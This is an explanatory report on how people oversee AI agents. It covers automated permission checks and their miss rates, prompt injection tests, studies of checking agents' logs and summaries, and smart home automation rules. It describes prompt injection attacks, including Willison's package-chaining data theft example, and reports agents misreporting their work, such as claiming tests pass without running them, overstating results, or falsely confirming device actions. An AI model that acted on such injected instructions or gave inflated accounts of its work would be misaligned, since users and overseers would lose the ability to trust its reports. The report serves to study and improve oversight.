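Two outside companies ran further tests for Anthropic. Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts on each of three recent Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This is little evidence of how well the check works, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average when Anthropic's latest models ran without it. The results for OpenAI's agent, Codex, are more informative about automated checks in general. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when it had full access and no check, and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's own check, Auto-review. OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review.

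The other company, Apollo Research, attacked the check itself. The table shows Apollo's result beside Anthropic's, but the tests used different material and different versions of the check, so the rows don't show a trend.

| Test of Claude Code's check | Number of cases | Share the check missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions that went beyond the user's request, March 2026 | 52 | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send private data out, March 2026 | 1,000 | 5.7% |
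| Dangerous commands from the tester study, August 2026 | 1,053 | 11% |
| Apollo's artificial attacks, after Anthropic had improved the check | Not published | 7% |

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's article, agrees that constantly asking people for confirmation doesn't make them safe and that the check is the better solution. But he points to the 11% it missed and asks for more independent confirmation. He also describes an attack he doubts any check could catch. A software package's instructions tell the agent to fetch files with a second package, which steals the user's data. The command looks like an ordinary part of the job. He would rather run agents without access to any data or tools that could do harm.

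Anthropic gives similar advice for high-stakes systems. In March it warned that auto mode was no "drop-in replacement for careful human review" on such systems, and in August it still recommended that people review changes to them personally. The study measured how people review prompts in the middle of other work, so it doesn't show how well a careful person makes one important decision with enough time.

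### People who know they are looking for threats

The browser game gives a rough idea of how much people improve when they expect danger. Its players knew that some of the agent's commands were threats and that they had to find them. In 409,000 decisions across more than 40,000 runs, the average player missed about a third of the threats, compared with 86% for Anthropic's testers.

scalex.dev reports large differences between kinds of threat. Players missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that erases a whole disk. They missed 35% of the commands that opened files the agent had no business reading, such as stored passwords. In an email program, Ruth might likewise notice "Delete all messages" more readily than "Forward 1 message", though the second could do more lasting damage.

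Players also refused many harmless commands. They blocked one, which clears out old working files, 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only about 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Some of the others who caught every threat did so by refusing nearly everything, which in real use would leave the agent unable to work.

The comparison with Anthropic's study is loose because the commands were different and the players were volunteers under time pressure. About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, far more than anyone sees at work, and the game's author says it isn't an academic study. But the direction of the difference is plausible, because someone who expects a threat every third prompt has a reason to read each one that Ruth, who may go months without a harmful prompt, lacks. Even with that advantage, players missed a third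 of the threats, so telling users to pay more attention won't be enough.

### From programming to most Claude apps

Hall (2026) reported on 9to5Mac that auto mode became the default for Claude Code subscribers on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, with a few exceptions such as a configuration for health data.

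On 22 October, Anthropic announced in a note added to its August article that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans from the following week. Enterprise administrators would get an email before the default changed for their accounts.

If Ruth is on one of these plans and her new sessions start in auto mode, the automated check will presumably review the emails Claude sends from her Gmail account instead of Ruth approving them herself. She should look at which mode the session is in before giving Claude a task that involves her mail.

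Anthropic says it used its findings to improve auto mode in all its products, but that the published data are specifically for Claude Code. The data may not apply well to other kinds of work. The check for programmers concentrates on actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems, and a programmer's agent can work for hours inside one project without taking any. Every email to a customer is irreversible and goes to an outsider, so those features can't distinguish good emails from bad ones. The check has to assess whether Ruth wanted the message, and Anthropic found that judging consent was the check's main weakness.

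Harmful emails can also look ordinary. Only someone who knows Ruth's plans can tell that "Friday at eleven works for me" is wrong. A test for everyday users would have to include mistakes like this, such as the wrong recipient or a price the owner never agreed to. Anthropic has not published results from such a test.

Automated checks also create a difficulty when they stop and leave the decision to the user, which happens in Claude Code after three blocks in a row. By then the user may not have followed the task for an hour, and the case is one the agent couldn't resolve safely. Bainbridge described a similar situation in 1983, in which an operator takes over from a machine just when the job is hardest. To support the user, Mitchell and colleagues recommend slowing users down at a few well-chosen points and designing screens that help them regain their understanding of what is going on.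 A product could combine these measures with an automated check that handles routine actions, saving the user's attention for the few decisions that need it.

### Asking less often, or at better moments

A product can also reduce prompts by limiting what the agent can reach. Programmers do this with a sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent can work freely because it can't affect anything outside. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. The nearest equivalent for Ruth is giving the agent read-only access to her mail.

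Zhou and colleagues looked at when people check an agent's work. In their preliminary study, eight people used three real agents and mostly checked the result only at the end. Seven of them disliked this. When the result was wrong, they had to look through the steps from the beginning to find the mistake, tell the agent how to correct it, and wait while it redid everything from there.

The researchers built a mathematical model to choose better times to check an agent's work. Each check takes time, but the longer an agent works unchecked, the more steps there are to search and redo after an error. In their shopping task, they assumed the agent had an 87.5% chance of getting each of eight steps right. The chance of getting all eight right is then 0.875 to the eighth power, or about 34%. The chance that step 3 is the first mistake is 0.875 × 0.875 × 0.125, or just under 10%.

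If the agent makes a mistake at step 3 and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo steps 3 to 8, which takes two minutes at 20 seconds a step. If the user checks after step 4, the agent redoes only steps 3 and 4, which takes 40 seconds. For every possible checkpoint, the model adds the time for the check to the expected time for finding and fixing a mistake and finishing the task. It works backwards from the last step to find the schedule with the lowest total. Less reliable agents should stop for checks more often.

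To test the model, the researchers recruited 48 people from a university community, 85% of whom used AI language models at least weekly. Each person supervised a simulated agent on shopping, image editing and a cooking game, once with checks at the chosen moments and once with a single check at the end. Checks at the chosen moments cut the average time by 13.5%, from about 265 seconds to 229, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them.

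The saving was about 29% for early errors and about 2% for errors in the middle, but for late errors the extra checks made the task 4.5% longer. Each check was also quicker, because people had to think about only the latest steps. A user who has time for only one check during a long task should therefore probably make it early.

The experiment provides weaker evidence about safety than about time. Participants were unlikely to develop approval fatigue, because the sessions lasted only about 15 minutes and the agent made a mistake in six of each person's seven tasks, which gave them reason to pay attention. The researchers compared their schedule only with a check at the end, not with a prompt at every step. The model also assumes that the agent can redo a wrong step, but an agent can't take back a sent email. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions include compulsory checks for high-stakes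 actions, whatever the agent's accuracy. Participants expected to need few checks for simple jobs such as filling a shopping basket, but agents often failed at these.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, compared four complete strategies for supervising an agent on live websites in a study with 48 people. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between user and agent and how closely they involved the user. The agent took problematic actions less often with plan-based strategies, but users' ability to stop such actions when they appeared didn't improve to the same degree. No strategy received the best user ratings in every respect.

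This fits the usage data from Claude Code, where people object to plans far more often than to single commands. But some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed took the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do, and a user who thinks so has little reason to watch what happens next. Chen and colleagues found that whether people stepped in depended partly on the controls they had and partly on whether they could recognise when a risky moment needed their judgement.

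Ruth's prompt about the email to the supplier should therefore look different from the routine ones. She is more likely to read it if it is the only prompt she gets that morning.

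## Checking an agent's work from its records and reports

A user who lets an agent work unwatched has to find its mistakes afterwards. Most products offer several records for this purpose, from a one-line answer to a list of every click. In three experiments from 2026, participants using such records failed to catch or correct between about a third and three-fifths of the mistakes.

### What the user gets

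Suppose someone asks an agent for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, and it returns an address. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) describe a run like this in which the agent chose the right filter and sorted by price but searched Highland Park instead of Detroit. The user might have any of these records to check.

| Record | What it contains | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | The address | Every choice behind it, including the wrong city |
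| Summary | A few sentences, generated by the agent's model, on how it found the answer | Steps that failed; the text may mention a filter that the agent never managed to apply |
| Source links | Addresses of pages the agent visited | The agent's search settings, because a link may open the page without them |
| Screenshots | Pictures of the page at certain moments | Anything further down the page, or anything that happened between two pictures |
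| Step list | Searches, clicks and retries in order | The few steps that matter, among many that don't |

The step list is the fullest record and the most tiring to read. Zhang and colleagues examined 96 runs by web agents, which averaged about 12 steps. Only about three steps per run helped to verify the answer. The rest were mostly scrolling, loading pages and failed attempts.

Sometimes an agent's answer has no source to check. In one run, an agent was asked which wheelchair-accessible bar was closest to a museum in Philadelphia, and it answered from its model's general knowledge instead of a web page. The answer might still have been right, but the user couldn't have told from the answer alone that the agent hadn't looked it up.

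### The Microsoft and Washington studies

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington tested how well people find errors in such records. They ran three studies with 12 participants each, using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows its plan, steps and screenshots. All the participants worked for a large technology firm and knew something about agents, so they probably did better than most people would.

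In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked. The result was wrong in one of nine completed attempts to put a pizza in a shopping cart, five of ten to collect tuna recipes, and ten of twelve to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits.

The answer to the aquarium task depends on several choices that the agent made but said little about. In six attempts, it couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three arrived at the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Two participants noticed that, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching. Assumptions like these are hard to spot in a step list, because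 the list has no entry for a price that the agent never looked up.

In the one failed pizza attempt, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the log, which listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart in the browser contained only two.

The second study compared three kinds of summary, which the researchers made by hand from finished runs. The Flowchart was a diagram of the agent's main steps. The Citation summary was a short text with phrases that opened the matching screenshots. The Specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, each ticked or unticked, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. Participants judged three answers with each kind of summary, and two of the three were wrong.

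| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39.1% | 91.7% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52.2% | 83.3% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65.2% | 100.0% | 525 seconds |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that they could have worked in a similar way. But an agent can take sensible steps and still misread a number in one of them, and a diagram of the steps won't show the error.

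The table doesn't prove that the Specification is the best format, because each summary came with different questions, and some may have been easier. The ticks also came from the agent's own record. If the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the researchers ticked it anyway, as an automatic system might.

For the third study, the researchers built a new display that linked the requirements and assumptions to the full step list and the screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half with the new display and half with a plain one. They had about five minutes per answer, and half of the answers were wrong.

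| Measure | Plain display | New display | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that they rejected with the plain display. The new display saved time, but participants missed just as many errors with it and were more confident when they did. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the row of green ticks contributed to this.

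### What twelve participants can show

Hedges' g measures how far apart two averages are, compared with how much the individual results vary:

g = (average with new display − average with plain display) ÷ standard deviation × small-sample correction

The average times to catch an error differ by about −41 seconds, where the minus sign means less time. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a single result from the average, is about 62 seconds. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives −0.67, and multiplying by the correction, here about 0.97, gives a g of −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Because the units cancel out, g can be used to compare effects on seconds and confidence ratings, but not to judge whether saving 41 seconds is worth the trouble.

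A confidence interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. For time, it runs from a very large saving to a slight delay. For accuracy, it runs from a medium loss to a large gain, so the display could still help a good deal. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero, and it is one of nine effects the researchers calculated. If there were no real effects and the nine were independent, the chance that at least one interval would exclude zero would still be about 37%.

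So readers shouldn't rely much on the exact sizes. A study of 12 people can show that a problem exists, as it did when a participant believed a log that the cart contradicted. Its results are more convincing if another study finds the same pattern.

Zhang and colleagues found something similar. They tested 14 people from a university, half of them from outside computing and engineering. Eight said they didn't use agent mode in their AI tools, which makes them a little closer to everyday users. The researchers' display reopens the pages an answer depends on, restores the agent's filters and highlights the evidence. Compared with ordinary links and a step list, it cut the average time for a correctly completed task from 168 seconds to 130. Confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 on a seven-point scale. Participants answered correctly 82% of the time instead of 75%, a difference that could easily be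 chance.

Participants corrected the agent's wrong answers in 68% of cases with the new display and 61% with the old one. Some mainly checked that the agent had taken the expected actions and didn't look closely at whether those actions were right. It seems fairly safe to conclude that better-organised evidence makes checking faster and people more confident, but it hasn't yet been shown to make them more accurate.

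### Silent defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how people check an agent's work. Their 36 participants, aged 19 to 35 and able to write at least basic Python, each completed six short programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a silent defect, a mistake that the supplied tests didn't detect. In the remaining two, it had a visible failure, with failing tests and a comment that pointed out the problem. The researchers had told everyone that the tests covered only basic functions and that passing them didn't guarantee correct code.

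Participants readily identified the visible failures, unsurprisingly, since they had to get the tests to pass before moving on. They fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The paper gives detection rates and confidence figures only for the tasks with silent defects. Average confidence on those tasks was 4.13 out of 5, and participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect. Those who fixed the defect were hardly more confident than those who missed it.

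People made at least one check beyond the compulsory tests in 65 of the 71 tasks. The table shows what happened in these tasks, from the first check to the repair.

| Stage | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| The code contained a silent defect | 71 |
| The participant made an extra check | 65 |
| A check concerned the specific requirements of the task | 40 |
| A check produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
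| The participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| The participant fixed it | 26, plus 2 by other routes |

One of the tasks was to calculate each member's total from approved charges, refunds and cancellations. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code wouldn't necessarily expose this error. Even a relevant test, such as one with a cancelled charge, would pass. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund did expose it, because the total should have been zero and wasn't.

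To find the defect, a person has to think of a particular mistake the agent could have made, then check something that mistake would have changed. Someone can rerun the example, and probably feel careful, without doing either. Participants got better at this with practice. After they saw their results for the first three tasks, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Their confidence barely changed, and they made extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks were relevant.

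A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this result is only suggestive.

Programming skill also helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though those groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This is mildly encouraging for Ruth, because checking her mail depends on knowing her customers and suppliers, and she knows them well.

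The 39% figure doesn't transfer to email because it depends heavily on the six defects the researchers chose. Depending on the defect, participants fixed it in between 1 and 9 of 12 tasks. But email users, too, can probably check an agent's work without testing for the errors it made. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) surveyed 16 Excel users, and 69% said they double-check AI calculations by hand, but adding up a column again won't reveal that the agent left out a row.

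### Why an agent's own account is weak evidence

The agent's own model writes the summary, so an agent that misreads a date will usually report the misread date. It can also give a false account of something it did correctly or of how it obtained information. Muse did the latter when Jason Aten questioned it.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' closing reports with logs of their actions in 5,851 programming sessions by real developers. The software around the agent records the log automatically, so the model doesn't write it. A typical session contained 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. Reports have to be short, but a user who carefully checks all four claims still learns nothing about the actions the report omits.

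Some claims had no matching action. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running any tests. Another reported sending its changes to a shared server, but the log contained no command that would have done so.

The researchers also found that when an agent departed from its plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more than the actions. So if Ruth approves "archive 380, delete 20, move the supplier call" and then reads a summary with the same three items, the match is only weak evidence that the agent did them. However, the study compared the order of broad types of action, so it doesn't show that the reported results were wrong.

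Asking a second AI model to check an agent's report may not help much. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model compare claims with the logs, then checked 99 of its decisions by hand. The model found support for 66 claims, but the human reader found it for only 36. The model overstated the support for these claims, but the researchers picked the 99 from the harder cases, so the numbers don't measure how often reports are false.

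Other research suggests that agents' errors about their own work often make it look better than it is. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 69.3% of the unfaithful claims overstated what the agent had achieved. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorted users' reports of failures and found that 10.3% involved an agent claiming an action it hadn't performed. One user learned only later that the agent hadn't updated one of 15 files. People rarely post about an agent's accurate reports, so the 10.3% doesn't measure how often agents make such false claims.

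*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) offers a hypothesis for why the errors tend to overstate success. During training, a model gets higher scores for work that looks complete. If the scoring can't distinguish finished work from a convincing report of it, an agent that reports covering only half of the files may score lower than one that claims to have covered them all.

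### Checks that don't depend on the agent

A check is independent when the agent's description of its work can't influence the result. For example, the mail program puts a copy of each message it sends in the sent folder, the shop creates the order page, and the bank records the payment, all without relying on the agent's summary.

A product's automatic log of commands is better evidence than an agent's summary, but a logged command to add fries to a cart doesn't prove that the shop added them.

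| The agent reports | Where to look | What the user can see there | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I emailed him" | Sent folder | The address, the exact text and the time | The message may have bounced |
| "I moved the meeting" | Calendar | The new time and the people invited | They may not be free |
| "I ordered the paper" | Order page on the shop's own site | Item, quantity, price and delivery address | The shop may be a scam |
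| "I paid the invoice" | Bank or card statement | The amount and who received it | The invoice may have been false |
| "I deleted the advertisements" | Trash folder | Which messages the agent deleted | Nothing is left to see once the trash is empty |

Opening these places directly is safer than following a link in the agent's report, because the link leads to the page the agent chose, which may be the wrong one. One participant in the Microsoft studies complained that citations push people to follow the agent's path, so they can't check the answer against other sources.

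Whether a record is independent of the agent also depends on the agent's permissions. An agent that can delete mail could remove a message from the sent folder or an order confirmation from the inbox, by mistake or because of a prompt injection. It can't alter a bank statement if it has no access to the bank account. The statement is therefore the strongest record for anything involving money, though a payment may take a few days to appear.

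### Ruth's inbox again

Ruth's agent has reported that it archived 380 messages, deleted 20 and moved her meeting. She should start with the sent folder, since she can't take an email back. She should read the message to the supplier, including his address and the proposed time, and then look at everything else sent in the last half hour. If she finds a second message that she didn't write, the agent has contacted someone it didn't mention, and she wouldn't have discovered this by checking only its claims.

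The user can check the calendar in a few seconds. The supplier call should be on Friday at eleven, and Thursday's staff meeting should still be at three. The agent's report, "moved your meeting", would be true even if it had moved the wrong one. Checking the trash takes perhaps a minute, since she only has to read the senders and subject lines of 20 emails.

The archive is harder to check, because she won't read 380 messages. A quick first check is to count what's left in the inbox. She had 412 messages, so 12 should remain, apart from any new mail. But the count would also be right if the agent had archived a customer's letter and kept a newsletter.

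Opening a few archived messages at random wouldn't help much either. If ten of the 380 were letters from customers, a random sample of 20 would miss all ten about 58% of the time. Ruth would do better to look for harmful mistakes, using the mail program's own search box to search the recently archived mail for her bank, her main customers and anything with an attachment. Like the equal refund in the programming task, each search would turn up something if the agent had made that particular mistake.

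These checks might take five minutes, which is reasonable after sorting 412 messages. If she had asked the agent only to move one meeting, she could have moved it herself in the time it takes to check. None of these folders would show which messages the agent opened and read. She would need the product's log for that, if it keeps one.

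## Standing rules and shared control in the home

In a home, an agent's mistakes have physical effects, such as a cold bedroom or an unlocked door. Many of its actions come from automations, standing rules that someone sets up once and that then run by themselves, often when nobody is watching. A rule also usually affects people in the home who didn't choose it. A mistake in Ruth's heating rule may leave her mother in the cold, whereas an email her agent wrongly archives is mostly Ruth's problem.

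### From a sentence to a rule

Suppose Ruth and her husband both carry phones, and her mother, who lives with them, doesn't have one. One morning Ruth tells the assistant, "Turn the heating down when we're out." A few years ago she would have built this rule from menus. Google now offers a feature called "Help me create", which builds automations from a description. Products differ in the details, but the process goes roughly like this:

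1. The assistant turns the sentence into a trigger, the change that starts the rule, and an action. Ruth's rule might become "When the last phone leaves the area around the house, set the thermostat to 16 degrees."
2. To do this, it has to fill in what she left open. "We" becomes two phones, "out" becomes a distance from the house, and "down" becomes a temperature.
3. The app saves the rule. After that, ordinary software can run it without the language model.
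4. The phones report their locations. When the second one leaves the area, the rule starts.
5. The service sends a command to the thermostat, perhaps through the thermostat maker's own service. If the link between the two accounts has expired, the command may never arrive.

The rule can work exactly as written and still do the wrong thing:

| Situation | What the phones indicate | What happens |
|---|---|---|
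| Ruth and her husband go to work, and her mother is away | Nobody is home | The heating goes down, as Ruth wanted |
| Her mother stays at home | Nobody is home | The heating goes down while she is there |
| Ruth forgets her phone on the kitchen table | Someone is home | The heating stays on all day |
| Ruth comes back at six | Someone is home | Nothing, so the house stays at 16 degrees |

The last case comes from the word "when". Huang and Cakmak, in *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming*, distinguish events, which happen at one moment, such as leaving the house, from states, which last for a while, such as being out. Ruth meant the state, and she expected the heating to come back on when she got home. The assistant wrote a rule for the event, so she needs a second rule to turn the heating back on. *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible*, a study of non-programmers,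 found that neither "if" nor "when" helps people understand the timing of a trigger.

Ruth could avoid most of this with a longer request: "While my phone and my husband's are both away, keep the heating at 16. When either of us comes back, set it to 20. Don't change anything if my mother is in." The last sentence is useful because the assistant can't carry it out without some way of detecting her mother, such as a motion sensor in her room. A good assistant would ask about that, but Ruth should still open the saved rule and check it. She won't get an approval prompt each time the rule runs, so saving it is much like granting a standing permission.

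A saved rule is at least predictable, like a mail filter, but some newer rules are less so. Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations* describes rules that start when Gemini recognises a camera event the owner has described in ordinary words. Ruth can read such a rule but can't tell from it what the model will recognise. Android Authority's *Gemini’s camera AI thinks Aussie wildlife are people and cats are raccoons* reports an Australian user's complaint that his cameras sometimes labelled kangaroos and wallabies as people. If he had a rule to turn on the lights when a person appeared, a wallaby could trigger it.

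### How people misread rules

Researchers studied these misunderstandings before language models could write the rules. In *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019), Brackenbury and colleagues tested whether 153 people online could predict what each of a series of if-then rules would do. Half the rules contained a bug from one of ten classes, which involved timing, the order of steps, or wrong expectations about how the system works. For most classes, participants found it harder to predict what a rule would do if it contained a bug. Reading a rule before saving it may therefore help least when the rule is wrong. The participants could at least read the rules, whereas someone who sets one up by voice may hear only a confirmation.

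People also make mistakes in rules for their own homes. Nandi and Ernst's *Automatic Trigger Generation for Rule-based Smart Homes* (2016) examined 96 rules that users had written for openHAB, an open-source system whose users are probably more technical than Ruth. About 80% had too few triggers. Suppose a rule should lower the blinds when the house is empty and the sun is out, but its only trigger is the last person leaving. If the sun comes out an hour later, the blinds stay up, because the system checks the weather only when the last person leaves.

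Several rules together are even harder to predict. Yarosh and Zave (2017), in *Locked or Not?*, studied a smart door lock with four features that could conflict and three rules for settling the conflicts. In one question, participants had to say whether the door was locked when someone who had driven home was still carrying in shopping five minutes later. According to Yarosh's blog post about the study, *87% of People Got This Question about Their Door Lock Wrong!*, 87% answered incorrectly. Nobody got every question right, and the person who came closest was a lawyer.

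The 87% is for a single question, which Yarosh presumably chose because the result was striking. The kind of mistake matters more than the figure. Participants tended to assume that the lock would keep the door locked even when leaving it open would be more convenient. People who wrongly believe a door is locked have no reason to check it, whereas those who wrongly believe it is unlocked will probably try the handle or lock it again.

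Software can find some of these errors, such as two rules with the same trigger that give a lock opposite commands. But Palekar (2019) points out that other errors depend on what the user meant. A rule that runs whenever a light turns on is wrong only if its owner wanted it to run after six in the evening. Similarly, software can't tell from Ruth's rule, "set the thermostat to 16 degrees", that she forgot about her mother.

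People may find it easier to describe the result they want than to write the rule. AutoTap, an experimental system, let beginners state what should always be true in the home and worked out the rules for them. Ruth, for example, might say that the house must never fall below 18 degrees while anyone is in it. Beginners made significantly fewer mistakes this way than when they wrote rules themselves. Some wishes are hard to state this way, however. In a separate survey of 447 people, more than 90% wrote a suitable requirement for some situations, but nobody managed it for others.

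People who notice that something is wrong may still struggle to fix it. In a study by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), 30 people spent 84 hours correcting faulty rules in a simulated home. *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs* describes the obstacles between noticing a fault and repairing it. If Ruth comes home to a cold house, the cause could be the rule, a phone's location, the thermostat or a second rule she has forgotten.

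### Living with someone else's settings

Geeng and Roesner (2019), in *Who's In Control?*, studied control in smart homes with several users. A later paper, *We Just Use What They Give Us*, drew on an online survey and hour-long interviews. It calls the people who add new functions to a home "pilot users" and the others "passenger users". This division was common in households with several users. These homes reflected the pilots' values, which made it harder for passengers to fit the devices into their daily lives.

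*Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes* (Zeng and Roesner, 2019) describes how the person who installs the devices can restrict other residents without intending to. Software can also restrict them. In *Control in Context* (2026), one man reports that if he adds a routine (an automation) in the app for his Tapo devices, his wife can't change it.

Residents who don't manage the devices may also misunderstand what a device does. *You, Me, and IoT* (2020), a study of how connected devices affect relationships, found that unclear documentation left people with contradictory ideas about device behaviour and data collection. Two people can then argue about the heating while each has a different rule in mind. Oslo Metropolitan University describes research in which a malfunction could leave the resident without control over the devices vulnerable, although the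 participants didn't see themselves as vulnerable.

This complicates the idea of user oversight, because the user who can see, judge and stop the system may not be the person it affects. Ruth can open the app at work, read the rule and delete it. Her mother feels that the room is cold but can't find out why without a phone.

A resident can still turn the dial on the wall, if there is one. Zaidi, Karanika and colleagues (2026), in *Control in Context*, surveyed 43 smart home owners, each with at least four smart devices, and interviewed eight of them. A third used routines. When the central system failed, people commonly went back to a switch or a single device's own app. One interviewee avoided routines except in the room where the family kept its animals.

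A manual control therefore has to keep working, and everyone at home has to know how to use it. Even then, Ruth's rule may turn the heating down again the next time both phones leave the house. A card beside the thermostat that explains what the rule does and how to override it would probably help her mother more than an account in the app.

### Gemini for Home and Alexa+

The newest assistants, Amazon's Alexa+ and Google's Gemini for Home, both date from 2025. Most of the public evidence about their errors comes from release notes and complaints. *What's new in Google Home* (Google, 2026) lists fixes, with a warning that Gemini helped write the notes and that they may need correcting. *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands* (Keverenge, 2026) covers the November fixes, and *Gemini’s rough patch with smart home controls has spread to Android Auto* (Horne, 2026) reports on problems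 with watches and cars.

| Problem | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong home | Google had to limit "turn off all lights" to the home the user is currently in | Google, March |
| Wrong devices | "Turn off the kitchen" now affects only the lights | Google, March |
| Wrong time | The assistant mixed up morning and evening when setting alarms | Google, May |
| False report | On watches, Gemini said it had controlled lights and air conditioners when nothing had happened | Horne, September |
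| No action | In rare cases, the assistant didn't set a sleep timer | Keverenge, November |

Google says it has fixed these faults. Several would be hard to notice at the time, since a person who sets a sleep timer may be asleep when it fails. The false reports are the most worrying for supervision because a user who turns off the heating from a train can't check the result directly, as they could with a lamp in the same room, and has only the assistant's report and perhaps a status page.

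Other errors are more obvious. Android Authority's *You might need to argue with Gemini* (2026) describes a user whose assistant said it couldn't play white noise, then played it after some encouragement. Schenck's *Google is cleaning up Home's messiest bugs* (2026) reports a fix for a bug that made Gemini say it had misunderstood commands nobody had given.

None of this shows how often the assistants fail. TechRadar's Dutch report *Google’s Gemini voor smart homes zorgt voor verwarring en bugs bij gebruikers* mentions a user whose assistant couldn't tell him whether his garage door was open, but also people for whom everything worked. There is even less evidence about Alexa+. Android Authority mentions one case in which Alexa+ made up a command and then argued with the user, which is hardly enough to compare it with Gemini.

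### Locks, histories, children and guests

Google has added some useful controls. Since November, Gemini has been able to ask which device a person means when several match the request. Owners of the Nest x Yale smart lock can see its history, manage its passcodes and schedule access for guests in the Google Home app. Parents can filter content, set quiet periods and pause access to devices, either for supervised accounts and guests or for the whole household. Child accounts can't use the new camera automations.

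These controls mostly limit when people can use the assistant and what content they get. As Google describes them, they don't let a family decide that a guest may turn on a lamp but not change the heating rule. Some features also apply to everyone. If one resident turns on Continued Conversation, which keeps the microphone active for a few seconds after an answer, it works for guests too.

Agents from other companies can now control devices in the home as well. In September Google introduced Home MCP, which connects agents such as Claude to Google Home. Digital Trends' *Your Google Home can now take orders from Claude* reports that Home MCP blocks agents from unlocking doors, and that Google warns of "unexpected or even undesired behavior". A block protects better than a confirmation because nobody can approve the action out of habit. In November Google also began letting these agents create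 and update automations, so Ruth could end up with rules that she neither wrote nor explicitly requested. She would be wise to check whether the block on unlocking doors also covers those rules.

So far this affects few people. Home MCP is in early access for American subscribers to a plan that costs $20 a month, and setting it up takes some technical skill.

An agent connected this way can also search the record of what devices have done. Tom's Guide's *Google just made a huge smart home move* gives the example question "What happened while I was out?" Asking this would help Ruth find out why the house was cold. But the answer might also tell her when her mother got up and who came to the door, even though only Ruth has to authorise the agent.

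There is little independent evidence of how well the safeguards work for voice purchases or for confirming that Alexa+ should unlock a door. No published study appears to examine how whole households, or older people in particular, supervise either assistant. Zaidi and colleagues published their paper in 2026 but finished their interviews in March 2024, before either product existed. Only about four of their survey respondents (9%) were 65 or older. Ruth's mother couldn't have taken part because she doesn't own any of the devices she lives with.

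## How people decide how far to trust an agent

Ruth can't read every email her agent sends or watch the heating rule every time it runs, so she has to take some of its actions on trust. Ideally she would check only the ones most likely to do damage. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that people have a good sense of which kinds of action they want to control, but struggle to tell whether a particular plan is right. Much of this evidence comes from students and programmers.

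### Performance, process and purpose

In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) reviewed research on trust in machines that predates AI agents. They concluded that trust guides people when a system is too complex for them to understand completely. In their account, people should base their trust on how well the system does its job (performance), how it does it (process), and what its makers built it for (purpose).

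Ruth's agent might have an excellent record of performance with newsletters. Its process matters when it emails a supplier, because taking the address from her contacts is safer than taking it from the last message it read. Its purpose matters too, because an assistant built to sort mail may be a poor choice for negotiating prices.

An agent's performance, process and purpose are all hard to judge. Ruth learns about its performance only from the actions she checks. To understand its process, she mostly relies on the agent's own account, which can be wrong. Its purpose is mixed, since the company wants it to be useful to her but, as Engadget points out, also wants access to large parts of her digital life.

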